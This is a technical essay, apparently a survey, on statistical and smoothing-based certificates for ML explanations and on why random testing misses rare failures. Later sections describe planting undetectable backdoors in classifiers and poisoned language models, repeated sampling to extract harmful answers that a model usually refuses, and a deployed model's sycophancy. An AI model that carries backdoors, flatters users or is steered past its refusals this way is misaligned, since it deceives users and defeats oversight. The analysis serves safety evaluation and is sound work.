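With a threshold of 0.5, a maximum score of 1 and an average of 0.95, the precision must be above 0.9. If the average is exact, this bound needs no confidence level because it involves no random draws.

Their search picks sets with a high average score. On the digits, sets the same size as Anchors' had a precision of 0.86, and sets of ten pixels had a precision of 0.99. The comparison favours their method, because the circuit that guided the search also supplied the completions for the test. On the adult data, fully sufficient sets needed 4.3 of 11 features on average, while two features were enough for an average precision of 0.95.

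All of these figures depend on how well the circuit matches the true conditional distribution. Wang and colleagues estimated precision from 10,000 draws, which by Hoeffding's formula gives a tolerance of about 0.014 at 95% confidence. That tolerance applies to precision under the circuit's distribution. If the circuit's probabilities for events differ from the true ones by up to η, the estimate can be off by a further η, and more draws won't reduce that error.

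A model that fits well overall can also fit poorly on the inputs a rule applies to. Suppose the circuit's probability for any event is within 0.001 of the truth. If a rule applies to 1% of inputs, the whole error may fall within that 1%, so the conditional precision can be wrong by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1. A precision of 0.85 could then be reported as 0.95, and a test of overall fit would not detect the error.

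*Distributionally robust and generalizable inference* (2022) separates these two sources of error for a model in which the distribution we sample is a randomly disturbed version of the one we care about. For a large number of draws N, the variance of the estimate is roughly

(1/N + c) × the variance of a single draw

where c measures the disturbance and doesn't depend on N. If c is 0.001, the two parts are equal at 1,000 draws. Going from there to a million draws reduces the variance only by about half, whereas the usual confidence interval becomes more than 30 times narrower.

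### Estimating precision directly from data

We could avoid modelling the distribution by using only real rows that match the explained input on the fixed features, but there may be very few of them. In a table of 10,000 rows, a rule that applies to 1.1% of them leaves 110. Even if the model gives all 110 the same output, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 2.7%. If the rule fixes ten pixels of a digit image, there may be almost no matching images.

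Amoukou and Brunel (2022), in *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules*, use rows that nearly match the explained input on the fixed features. They train a random forest on the data and send the input down each tree. Where a tree splits on a fixed feature, the input follows the usual branch, and where it splits on a free feature, the input follows both. Rows that end up in the same leaves as the input count as its neighbours. The estimated precision is the weighted share of neighbours with the same output as the input. This method needs only the model's outputs on existing data, so it doesn't require generating new completions or modelling how the features are distributed.

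On three tables, the resulting rules agreed with the model on 95% to 97% of the unseen rows they covered, compared with 92% to 96% for Anchors. They also covered slightly more rows. The longest rules had seven to nine conditions, compared with 11 to 21 for Anchors. Amoukou and Brunel attribute Anchors' longer rules to its sampling the features as if they were independent. Seldon's code doesn't quite fit that description, because it takes the free values from a single row and so breaks only their link with the fixed features.

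Amoukou and Brunel prove that their estimator is consistent, meaning it converges to the true precision as the amount of data grows. The proof assumes that the rows within each group of neighbours become more alike and more numerous. But the theorem doesn't bound the error for a given table, so it gives no tolerance or confidence level. With 5,000 rows, the neighbours may still differ from the input on a fixed feature in a way that affects the model's output. An auditor who attached a Clopper–Pearson bound to their count would be treating these rows as exact matches.

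Like the global sets computed from a fixed dataset, whole-row sampling gives results that apply to the rows and not to the population they came from. If a program draws 10,000 completions from a table of 1,000 rows, it can estimate the precision over those rows to within about 0.014. But the table is itself a sample of only 1,000 from the population, so Hoeffding's tolerance for the precision over the population is 0.043. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) notes the same limit for exact explanations based on a dataset's rows.

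### Completions unlike anything in training

Most samplers produce some completions unlike anything in the model's training data. Wang and colleagues argue that we may not care how a model classifies inputs that are very unlikely or impossible. If strange completions change the output, they lower the precision, and the search has to add features that would be unnecessary for real inputs.

Unrealistic completions can also raise the precision. Suppose a digit classifier labels every image of random noise as an 8. Under uniform sampling of the pixels, the empty set then has a precision close to 1 for any image that the model labels as an 8. The certificate would be true, but it would not explain how the model recognises a handwritten 8. For an image of a 3, an explanation under the same sampler would have to fix enough pixels for the model to predict a 3 even when the rest are random.

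Bassan, Eliav and Gur try to solve this by changing how the network is trained. Their network returns a prediction and a score for each feature, and the features with high scores form the explanation. During training, each input goes through the network a second time with every feature outside the explanation replaced. Training penalises changes in the prediction and large explanations. The replacement values can be a constant baseline, random draws or the result of an attack, so the network is trained on the same kind of mixed input that the test will use.

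With uniformly random pixels, the explanations for handwritten digits shrank to 0.65% of the image, or about five pixels, and kept the output for 99.1% of test images. Accuracy rose slightly. On larger images, models trained against attacks lost 2 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 4.7 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. On ImageNet, the explanations kept the output under attack for only 81% of images. The extra pass roughly doubles the computation for training.

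Retraining makes the completions more familiar to the network, but it doesn't make them realistic. It also doesn't help an auditor explain a model already in use, because it produces a different model. Five pixels can't show a person which digit is in the picture. The network may well have learned to classify images of noise with a few informative pixels, which has little to do with reading handwriting.

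### Carrying a certificate over to another distribution

An auditor often samples from one distribution while the model's users care about another, such as the inputs it will meet in deployment. A certificate can still be useful if the two aren't too far apart. Write P(z) for the probability of a completion z under sampling and Q(z) for its probability in deployment, given the same fixed features. Suppose that no completion is more than B times as likely in deployment as in sampling, so that Q(z) ≤ B·P(z) for every z. The failure rate in deployment is the sum of Q(z) over the completions that change the output. Each term is at most B·P(z), so

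failure rate in deployment ≤ B × failure rate in sampling

The bound adds no statistical uncertainty, so it holds at the certificate's confidence level. If an auditor has shown with 95% confidence that the failure rate in sampling is at most 0.1%, and B is 5, then the rate in deployment is at most 0.5% with the same confidence. For the same B, an auditor who needs a failure rate of at most 1% in deployment has to certify 0.2% in sampling, which takes 1,497 draws without a failure instead of the 299 needed to certify 1%.

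In the five-feature example, each completion has a probability of 1/8 under uniform sampling, and the damaging one has a probability of 0.6 under whole-row sampling. The ratio is 4.8, the highest of any completion, so the bound is 4.8 × 1/8 = 0.6, which equals the failure rate under whole-row sampling. For the conditional distribution, the highest ratio is 4, so the bound is 0.5, although the true failure rate is 0.05. The gap arises because the bound covers the worst case, in which the completions that become more common are the ones that fail.

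B can become enormous when there are many features. Suppose 100 free binary features are independent, and in deployment each equals 1 with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5. The completion with all ones is then 1.2^100, or about 80 million, times as likely as under uniform sampling. No finite B exists if deployment includes a completion that the sampler can never produce. This happens with a constant baseline, and with sampling whole rows from a table when deployment includes a combination that isn't in the table. The bound also gives little protection against adversaries who pick the inputs, because they can put all the probability on one failing completion.

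We can relax the condition to allow for a few unusual inputs. If the ratio exceeds B only for completions whose total probability in deployment is at most η, the deployment failure rate is at most B times the failure rate under sampling, plus η. The auditor then has to know η as well as B. Both numbers have to come from data about deployment or from an argument about how the inputs arise, because running the model on more completions can't provide them.

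When several distributions are plausible, the auditor can keep B small by sampling from a mixture of them. If half of the draws use uniform sampling and half use whole rows, each completion is at least half as likely in the mixture as in either distribution alone, so B is at most 2 for both. A failure rate of at most 0.1% in the mixture then guarantees a rate of at most 0.2% under each distribution, however many features there are.

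## Stability certificates and smoothed models

Many explanation methods for images and text hide the free features, for example by setting them to zero, and check that the model gives the same output from the explanation alone. This check doesn't show whether the output stays the same when a few hidden features are restored to their original values.

DebugML, a blog where the researchers behind this line of work present their results, gives an example. A Vision Transformer, an image network that processes a picture as a grid of square patches, labels a photograph as a sea turtle. It gives the same label when it sees only the patches that LIME selected. Revealing three more patches changes the label to "coral reef".

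### Hard stability and the stability rate

An explanation is hard-stable with radius r if revealing any set of up to r hidden features leaves the output as it was with the explanation alone. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) introduced this property as "incremental stability". Jin and colleagues relaxed it to a probability. The stability rate at radius r is the share of all sets of up to r hidden features that leave the output unchanged when revealed, so hard stability means a rate of 1.

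Both definitions compare outputs with the model's output on the explanation alone. That output may differ from the one on the full input, so an explanation can be stable around the wrong label. Xue and colleagues call an explanation consistent if the two outputs agree, and checking this takes one extra model run.

In the five-feature model, the input is (1, 0, 0, 1, 1). With only {1, 3} visible and the rest set to 0, the weighted sum is 5, which just reaches the threshold. Revealing feature 5 lowers the sum to 4 and changes the output, so {1, 3} isn't hard-stable even with radius 1. Revealing feature 4 as well raises the sum to 6 and restores the output. Of the four ways to reveal at most one more feature, including revealing none, three keep the output, so the stability rate at radius 1 is 3/4. The rate is 5/7 at radius 2 and 3/4 again at radius 3, so a larger radius can give a higher rate.

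A sufficient set is hard-stable at every radius, because every partly revealed input is one of its completions. But a set can be hard-stable at every radius without being sufficient, and {1, 4} is an example. With features 1 and 4 visible, the sum is 7, and revealing any other features never takes it below 6. Yet {1, 4} has a precision of only 5/8 under uniform sampling, because setting feature 3 to 1 can change the output. A stability test never sets feature 3 to 1, because it only switches each free feature between its hidden value and its original value, and for feature 3 both are 0.

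The stability rate is thus a kind of precision with an unusual sampling distribution. It can still distinguish explanations that look alike. One of DebugML's examples compares LIME with SHAP, a method that scores features by their average effect across many combinations of the others. The two methods select similar parts of an image, but at radius 2, LIME's explanation has a stability rate of 0.37 and SHAP's has 0.76.

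### Estimating the rate by sampling

The Stability Certification Algorithm of Jin and colleagues estimates the stability rate in three steps:

1. Choose how many features to reveal, from 0 to r, with each number k weighted by how many sets of k hidden features exist.
2. Choose that many hidden features at random and reveal them.
3. Run the model and record whether the output is the same as with the explanation alone.

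The first step makes every set of up to r features equally likely. After N repetitions, the share of unchanged outputs estimates the rate. The algorithm's two theorems apply Hoeffding's formula and the zero-failure formula to this estimate.

Jin and colleagues illustrate the method in an early draft with a photograph of a cardoon. They reveal up to four patches in addition to those in a SHAP explanation, and the predicted label stays the same in 96.7% of 150 draws. Subtracting the tolerance of 0.1 gives a lower bound of 0.867 on the stability rate, with 90% confidence. A one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound on the same draws would be higher, at about 0.939.

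The main experiments also used 150 draws per estimate. They covered 2,000 ImageNet photographs, each divided into 196 patches, and 10,653 short texts from TweetEval, a collection of tasks such as detecting irony or hate speech. Jin and colleagues tested a Vision Transformer and two ResNets (an older kind of image network) on the photographs, and the language model RoBERTa on the texts. Each explanation contained the top quarter of the features as ranked by LIME, SHAP, one of two gradient-based methods, or a random ordering.

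On the image networks, explanations from LIME and SHAP had the highest stability rates, and every method did better than random selection. On RoBERTa, the methods were harder to tell apart. The comparison helps in choosing between explanation methods on a given model, but a tolerance of 0.1 is coarse. An explanation with an estimated rate of 0.95 might have a true rate of only 0.85.

### Where the draws fall

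In these experiments, an explanation includes 49 of the 196 patches, which leaves 147 hidden. There are 147 ways to reveal one patch and 10,731 ways to reveal two, so at radius 2 about 98.6% of the draws reveal two patches. If revealing any single patch changed the output but revealing any pair did not, the stability rate would still be 0.986.

The imbalance remains at larger radii. For r = 10, about 93% of the draws reveal exactly ten patches. Once r passes half the number of hidden features, most of the possible sets contain about half of those features, and the radius hardly matters. Jin and colleagues report rates for additions of up to 100 patches, where about 95% of draws reveal between 62 and 85, so the rate is almost the same as with no limit on the number of patches.

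Jin and colleagues mention a more cautious alternative, which estimates a separate rate for each number of revealed features and reports the lowest. Doing this for one to ten features, with the same tolerance and 90% confidence overall, takes 265 draws for each number, or 2,650 in total. The extra computation seems worthwhile when a user wants to know about small additions.

The smallest radii don't need sampling. At radius 1, running the model on all 147 additions gives the exact answer in fewer runs than the 150 draws. At radius 2, an exact answer takes about 11,000 runs, which is practical for a single explanation.

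### What "certifying hard stability" leaves open

Jin and colleagues present the zero-failure theorem as a certificate for hard stability, but it only bounds the share of additions that change the output. If the output stays the same in all 150 draws, that share is at most about 1.5%, with 90% confidence. For r = 10 there are about 10^15 possible additions, so up to about 15 trillion of them could still change the output.

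The gap matters even at a small radius such as 3, where there are 529,544 sets to choose from, including the empty one. If exactly one of them changes the model's prediction from sea turtle to coral reef, 150 draws have about a 0.03% chance of finding it. Someone who can choose which patches to reveal may find it much faster, for example by following the model's scores. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates are "statistical rather than robustly adversarial" and may not be enough in some high-stakes settings.

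### A worst-case guarantee from an average

Random samples can support a worst-case guarantee if we replace the model with one whose scores change slowly as the input changes. Randomized smoothing does this by averaging the model's outputs over random changes to the input. The randomly changed versions of two nearby inputs largely overlap, so their averages are close. If one class has a clear lead at one input, it also leads at every nearby input.

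Standard randomized smoothing, which *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes, adds Gaussian noise to the input and returns the class that the original model predicts most often. The smoothed model is guaranteed to return the same class for every input within a certain distance of the original. The paper uses the same principle to certify, pixel by pixel, that an explanation is robust to small changes to the image.

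Noise of this kind doesn't suit stability. Xue and colleagues point out that adding noise to a mask can give hidden features non-zero values, so the model sees parts of the input that it shouldn't. Their method, multiplicative smoothing (MuS), hides features at random instead. Let h be the original model, which gives each class a score between 0 and 1. The smoothed model keeps each visible feature with probability λ, hides it otherwise, and averages h's scores over these random masks. The guarantee follows in four steps:

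1. Reveal one more feature, and apply the same random mask before and after. With probability 1 − λ, the mask hides the new feature. The model h then receives the same input both times and gives the same scores.
2. With probability λ, the mask lets the new feature through, and each score can change by at most 1. On average, each score therefore changes by at most λ.
3. If we reveal r features, the probability that the mask lets any of them through is at most rλ, so each average score changes by at most rλ.
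4. At worst, the leading class loses rλ and the runner-up gains rλ. The leader stays ahead as long as its lead was more than 2rλ.

The guaranteed radius is therefore

r = (highest smoothed score − second-highest smoothed score) / (2λ)

rounded down to a whole number, with both scores computed from the explanation alone. For instance, if λ = 1/8 and the two highest scores are 0.8 and 0.1, the radius is 0.7/0.25 = 2.8, which covers two features. With 48 hidden patches, that rules out a change of label for all 1,176 ways of revealing one or two of them, and we don't have to run the model on any of these.

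Sampling can also estimate the scores. Hoeffding's bound applies to scores as well as to agreements because it requires only that each draw lie between 0 and 1. For an ImageNet model, 2,120 random masks are enough to estimate all 1,000 class scores to within 0.05 at 95% confidence. In the example, the true lead is then at least 0.6, and the radius is still 2. The 95% confidence applies only to the estimated lead at this one input. If the estimate is within its tolerance, the guarantee holds for every addition within the radius, including one chosen by an adversary.

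Xue and colleagues remove the sampling altogether. The argument above requires each feature to be kept with probability λ, but the features needn't be kept independently. Their method assigns each feature at random to one of 64 positions on a dial. A window covers a fraction λ of the dial, and the mask keeps the features inside it. Turning the window through all 64 positions gives only 64 masks, and each feature is kept in exactly a fraction λ of them. Running h on all 64 gives the smoothed scores exactly, so the certificate needs no confidence level. The guarantee holds for any assignment of features, though an unlucky one could make the predictions worse.

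### The price of smoothing

The guarantee applies only to the smoothed model. If a hospital keeps using the original network, that network may still change its label after one added patch. Using the smoothed model instead takes 64 runs per prediction with the setup above.

The radius r is also limited to at most 1/(2λ) for any input, because the lead can't exceed 1. Guaranteeing one added feature requires λ to be at most 1/2, which hides at least half of the visible features on average. For four features, λ must be at most 1/8.

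Covering every possible addition would require far heavier masking. Xue and colleagues divide images into 64 patches and use explanations of 16, which leaves 48 hidden. They note that every combination could be covered by pairing a guarantee for adding patches to the explanation with one for removing patches from the full image. Each guarantee would need a radius of 24, so λ could be at most 1/48. The network would then receive, on average, a third of a patch when given only the explanation.

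Xue and colleagues tested MuS on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, using a Vision Transformer they had fine-tuned on masked images. DebugML reports that, for λ = 1/8, about 20% of the images had explanations that were both consistent and stable up to a radius of at least 1% of the image. One patch is 1.6% of an image, so a 1% radius covers a whole patch only if the researchers rounded the radii down to whole patches before counting.

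The true radii may be much larger than the guaranteed ones. In a separate test on 250 images, an attack that searched for damaging additions often found none, even when it could reveal up to half of the image. This suggests that the guarantee is very conservative, although the attack may have missed some damaging additions. The four-step argument assumes that whenever a new feature gets through the mask, it changes the scores by the maximum amount in the most damaging direction, which is unlikely for most images.

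Accuracy falls as λ decreases, especially for ResNet50. The transformers lose less, which Jin and colleagues suggest is because they were originally trained with random masking. Xue and colleagues describe the overall loss of accuracy as small, but Jin and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the earlier paper, call the trade-off severe. The two groups may have different radii in mind, since a moderate λ can preserve much of a transformer's accuracy but guarantees a radius of only one or two patches.

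In their own comparison, Jin and colleagues report that sampling gives useful certificates at radii far beyond the MuS limit of 1/(2λ). On RoBERTa, MuS is competitive at small radii, but only with a very heavily smoothed model. They conclude that the sampling certificates are stronger, which is true of the radius. However, MuS rules out every harmful addition within its radius, while sampling only limits how common harmful additions are. A user worried about accidental changes might prefer the larger radius, but only the MuS guarantee protects against an adversary.

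### Smoothing to raise the stability rate

Jin and colleagues also found that smoothing can help even when it is too weak to give much of a worst-case guarantee. Random masking with λ at 0.5 or more generally raised the stability rate while preserving most of the accuracy. Among the image networks, the improvement was clearest for the two ResNets. These tests used 200 photographs and 200 texts, with randomly selected explanations.

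They explain the effect by writing the model's score as a sum of terms, one for each set of features, where a term counts only if its whole set is visible. Random masking multiplies the term for a set of k features by λ^k, so it weakens interactions between many features most. From this they derive that if their method guarantees a stability rate of at least 1 − Q for the original model, the rate for the smoothed one is at least 1 − λQ. Q depends on the size of the terms and the distance to the decision boundary, where the output changes.

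The proof mistakenly omits the terms that combine a revealed feature with one already in the explanation. Suppose the score is 1 if features 1 and 2 are both visible and 0 otherwise, and the explanation is {1}. Revealing feature 2 changes the output, yet Q is 0, which would mean the explanation is perfectly stable. Including the omitted terms in Q repairs the result. The repaired result still assumes that smoothing leaves the distance to the boundary unchanged, and it compares guaranteed minimums rather than actual rates. The experiments are therefore better evidence for mild smoothing than the theorem is.

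### Circuits that survive changes to the data

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to explanations made of a network's internal parts. A circuit is a small subnetwork that is supposed to produce one behaviour, such as recognising crocodiles. To find it, researchers run a discovery algorithm on a set of examples, such as 50 crocodile photographs. The algorithm scores the network's neurons or connections and keeps the highest-scoring ones. But adding or replacing a few photographs can substantially change the circuit.

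Anani and colleagues therefore smooth the discovery algorithm. They delete each example with probability q, run the algorithm on what remains, and repeat this 1,000 times. Each run counts as one vote to include or exclude each component. The method certifies a component as "in" if its true share of inclusion votes is above a threshold t, and as "out" if its true share of exclusion votes is above t. It abstains on the others and leaves them out of the circuit.

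The true shares are unknown, so each decision needs a statistical test on the 1,000 votes. The method uses a separate, earlier sample to choose whether to test a component for inclusion or exclusion, so the choice doesn't bias the test. It also divides α = 0.001 by the number of components, which is 3,840 for the image network ResNet-101.

The guarantee follows from an argument like that for MuS. Suppose someone adds, removes or replaces r examples. With probability q^r, the random deletion removes every example affected by these edits, and the algorithm sees the same data as before. A component's share of the votes can therefore fall by at most 1 − q^r. If the share was above t, it stays above one half as long as q^r ≥ 1.5 − t. This gives the certified radius

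r = ln(1.5 − t) / ln q

again rounded down. For a vote threshold of 0.95 and a deletion probability of 0.9, it is ln 0.55 / ln 0.9 = 5.67, so the guarantee covers any five edits to the dataset. With 50 photographs, however, the algorithm would see only five per run on average. For images, Anani and colleagues mostly use q = 0.6, which leaves 20 photographs per run but reduces the radius to 1.

Their theorem states that the certified circuit stays the same for every dataset within this radius. The proof shows only that a certified component keeps its majority, which is slightly weaker. After an edit, the component's share could fall from 96% to 60%, which is below the threshold, and the method would abstain and drop it from the circuit. Within the radius, a component can't go from certified "in" to certified "out", or the reverse.

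Anani and colleagues tested the circuits by switching off the rest of the network. They found circuits for 100 ImageNet classes and also tested them on photographs of objects in unusual settings (OOD-CV), photographs selected because they fool standard classifiers (ImageNet-A), and blurred photographs (ImageNet-C). The table gives the results for ResNet-101, with each method at the circuit size where it was most accurate.

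| Test images | Accuracy, full network | Accuracy, ordinary circuit | Accuracy, certified circuit | Share of neurons kept, ordinary | Share of neurons kept, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% | 70% | 34% |
| OOD-CV | 20% | 73% | 93% | 40% | 27% |
| ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% | 94% | 40% | 34% |
| ImageNet-C | 57% | 72% | 92% | 70% | 42% |

The certified circuits were smaller and more accurate on all four. They also beat a simple majority vote over the same 1,000 runs, so the stricter threshold adds a benefit beyond averaging. On a Vision Transformer, their accuracy was within about two percentage points of that of the ordinary circuits. For three tasks on GPT-2 Small, an early language model, the certified circuits kept accuracy at 100% with 38% to 75% fewer connections. Because the program stores each example's scores and reuses them, 1,000 runs of the ResNet-101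 search take only about 2.4 times as long as one.

The accuracy figures are not evidence that the circuits explain the network. Anani and colleagues tested each class's circuit only on images of that class. A crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to every image would score 100%, so the test can't distinguish recognising crocodiles from a bias towards that answer. A faithful circuit should also reproduce the network's mistakes. On ImageNet-A, the full network is right on 7% of images and the certified circuits on 94%, so they disagree on at least 87%.

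Very large radii are also less impressive than they look. For the language tasks, Anani and colleagues certify radii of up to 59 edits using 100 example prompts and a deletion probability of 0.99. A random sub-dataset then contains one prompt on average, and 37% of them are empty. A component can therefore win 95% of the votes only if the algorithm also selects it when given no prompts, or if the program redraws empty samples. The formula doesn't allow for redrawing.

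A radius of 50 or more also makes it impossible to certify a component "in" for one 100-prompt task and "out" for another, however different the tasks are, if both certificates use the same algorithm and settings. Mixing half the prompts from each task gives a dataset that is 50 edits from both originals, so the majority vote on the mixture must agree with both certificates. A radius that is small relative to the dataset avoids this problem. On images, Anani and colleagues reached a radius of 59 with 1,000 photographs per class, and the certified circuits still outperformed the ordinary ones.

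Certifying faithfulness requires a different kind of proof. Anani and colleagues cite concurrent work by Hadad, Katz and Bassan, who use a neural-network verifier to prove that a fixed circuit remains faithful under small changes to the input. That work relies on exact verifiers, which restrict it to small models and datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10.

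## Rare failures that random samples miss

Every certificate based on random draws, including the sampling certificates for stability, only bounds the failure rate. If N independent draws contain no failures, the failure rate is at most about 3/N with 95% confidence, by the zero-failure formula derived earlier. A cleverer analysis of the same draws can't lower this bound, because a model with a failure rate of 3/N would produce N draws without a failure about one time in 20.

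Ten thousand random draws without a failure are consistent with anything from zero to about 300 failures in a million uses.

Suppose an explanation leaves 30 binary features free, and exactly one of the 1.07 billion completions changes the output. An auditor needs about 3.2 billion random draws for a 95% chance of drawing that completion. Checking every completion once would take only about a third as many runs, because random draws often repeat.

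### From a clean test to a million uses

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to safety tests of language models. AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model handles all of them safely, its rate of harmful answers could still be one in 174. The largest test set that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, and the rate could still be one in 701 for a model that handles all of those safely. The table uses Kaur's figures for the chance that a flawed model passes with no failures, and adds the number of failures to expect afterwards.

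| True failure rate | Clean in 520 tests | Clean in 2,100 | Clean in 10,000 | Clean in 100,000 | Failures in a million uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | <0.1% | <0.1% | <0.1% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | <0.1% | <0.1% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | <0.1% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 10 |

Kaur concludes that current test sets are adequate for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. These figures hold only if the tests are independent, but many benchmark prompts are paraphrases of one another. If the prompts come in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 150 independent ones. A program that draws completions at random avoids this problem.

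*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that a typical evaluation has hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. The expected number of failures is the failure rate times the number of uses, so small differences in test results can become large ones in deployment. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) points out that models with similar benchmark scores may differ tenfold in expected failures.

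Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing, if all failure rates seemed equally likely beforehand. By the same reasoning, 10,000 draws without a failure give an even chance that the next 10,000 uses will have none, but only about a 1% chance that the next million will have none.

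### A failure that nobody will ever draw

The 1,000-feature linear model from Subercaseaux and colleagues shows that a failure can be very rare but still easy to find. The model's smallest sufficient set has 251 features, but the first feature alone has a precision above 0.999999, and in fact much closer to 1 than that.

With the first feature fixed, the sum is 1,000 plus the number of ones among the other 999 features. It has to reach the threshold of 1,250, so the output changes if there are at most 249 ones. Under uniform sampling the average is 499.5, so the number of ones has to fall short of its average by at least 250.5. Hoeffding's bound e^(−2Nε²), with N = 999 and Nε = 250.5, gives

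Pr[ output changes ] ≤ e^(−2 · 250.5² / 999) ≈ e^(−125.6) ≈ 3 × 10^−55

An exact calculation puts the probability that a random completion changes the output at about 3 × 10^−59. A computer making a billion draws a second would need around 10^42 years, on average, to find one such failure. Failures are this rare even though there are about 10^242 of them, because there are more than 10^300 completions altogether.

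Someone who can choose the input can produce a failure without searching, by setting any 750 of the free features to zero. The sum is then 1,249, just below the threshold.

The bound of 10^−55 comes from knowing the weights, and no auditor could have reached it by sampling. A million random samples without a failure would have shown only that the failure rate is at most about three in a million. Neither bound protects against an opponent who chooses the inputs.

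How much these failures matter therefore depends on how inputs reach the model. Failing inputs may turn up by accident, scattered among ordinary ones, they may be typical of one group of users, or someone may construct them on purpose.

### Scattered accidents

If failures have no pattern and the inputs in use follow the sampling distribution, the user can rely on the certificate's limit on the total failure rate. They can multiply that limit by the number of uses and decide whether that many failures would be acceptable. Three hundred failures in a million uses might be acceptable for film recommendations but not for drug doses.

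The auditor doesn't have to find the individual causes of failure, which can be extremely rare. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A program with 1,000 such faults would fail about once every five years, and repairing one would barely change that rate.

A repair also changes the program. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a fix can introduce a new and worse fault, and that the only way to gain confidence in it seems to be another long run without failures. The same applies when a developer retrains a model after a failure. The old draws came from a different model, so the auditor has to start counting again.

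### Failures concentrated in one group

Suppose a bank uses the 1,000-feature model, and the 999 small features record a customer's past transactions. For most customers about half of these are 1, but for new customers each is 1 with probability 0.2. The model then changes its output for almost every new customer.

If one customer in 10,000 is new and only new customers have failures, 10,000 draws from real customer records include no new customers, and so no failures, about 37% of the time. The auditor then reports a failure rate of at most three in 10,000. This bound is correct for the average over all customers, where the true rate is about one in 10,000, but it doesn't apply to new customers, for whom failure is nearly certain.

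The average also changes when the bank's customers do. If an advertising campaign makes one customer in ten new, the failure rate rises to about 10%, more than 300 times the certified limit. An auditor who foresaw the campaign could apply the earlier rule for carrying a certificate over to another distribution. But new customers would be 1,000 times as common, so B would be 1,000 and the rule would guarantee only that the failure rate is at most 30%. Sampling a few new customers directly would be far more useful, but the auditor would need to know that this group mattered.

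A deployed language model has failed in a similar way. *Expanding on Sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made the model too eager to agree with users. OpenAI's evaluations before release had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. There is no evidence that the testers drew an unlucky sample. More samples of the same kind would probably have given the same reassuring result, because the tests didn't capture what went wrong. The case is therefore evidence of poor coverage, but it doesn't show that the failure was rare.

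### Failures triggered on purpose

If an attacker chooses the inputs, they no longer follow the sampling distribution, and a certificate limits only how often random guesses succeed. If the failure rate is at most three in 10,000, an attacker who tries random completions needs at least 3,300 attempts on average to find a failure.

Attackers can usually do better. In the linear model, an attacker who can run the model but not see its weights could set the free features to zero one at a time and would succeed after 750 steps. Language models choose their words partly at random, and Jones and colleagues found that requests a model usually refuses can still produce harmful answers if someone sends them often enough. If a request has a one in 1,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, sending it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of producing at least one.

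Testing whether a model resists attackers requires attacking it. Kaur considers a hypothetical expert team that would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the team fails, the odds that the model is acceptable rise ninefold. A fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide as much evidence, if the unsafe model fails on one prompt in 1,000 and the acceptable one on one in 2,000. However, the team's whole campaign counts as a single trial, even if it includes hundreds of prompts. The testers must also measure the team's 90% success rate on a model they know is unsafe, and Kaur says developers almost never report this measurement.

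### Backdoors that no query reveals

Even a skilled team can be certain to miss a rare failure if the model's trainer planted it. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets someone with a secret key change the model's output by slightly altering the input. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) describes a bank that hires an outside company to train its loan classifier. The company could plant a backdoor, then sell customers small edits to their applications that guarantee approval.

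Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a malicious trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the original and altered versions differ. This holds even if an auditor can query both versions and choose each query based on earlier answers. Seeing examples of inputs edited to trigger the backdoor doesn't help an observer make new ones.

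The theorem rests on three conditions:

- Secure digital signatures exist, which is a standard assumption in cryptography.
- The auditor has a realistic amount of computing time, which formally means polynomial time.
- The auditor can run the model but can't inspect its inner workings.

Statistical certificates can still be true under the theorem. Random draws are one kind of query, so the two versions give the same answers in any feasible sample, except with negligible probability. Their precisions are practically equal, and a certificate that is true of one version is true of the other. But if the secret edit changes only free features, the certified set isn't sufficient, and no feasible number of draws will reveal this.

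A backdoor can stay hidden even from an auditor who has the complete model and its training data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for two simple kinds of training algorithm, under further cryptographic assumptions. They also examine a defence that adds random noise to each input, similar to the smoothing described earlier. It can disable a backdoor if the defender knows how large the secret edits are, but a trainer who knows the noise in advance can design a backdoor that still works.

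These results show that such backdoors are possible but are not evidence that any deployed model has one. They also require an attacker who controls more than the training data's labels. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies attackers who can influence training only through the labels on poisoned examples. For their backdoor to work, the model has to learn the rule that separates triggers from ordinary inputs. A defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore repeat the training and learn the rule too.

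Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together when the trigger rule was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard. The result is encouraging for a developer who controls training but worries about contaminated data. But it doesn't make random testing sufficient, because the defender needs examples of triggers and random draws are unlikely to include any.

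### The older argument about software

Engineers faced the same limit decades ago, when computers began to control aircraft and reactors. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, call software ultrareliable if it fails less than once in 10 million hours. A common requirement for aircraft was stricter: a failure probability of one in a billion for a 10-hour flight. Software that just meets this requirement fails once in 10 billion hours on average. Testers would expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure if they ran a single copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

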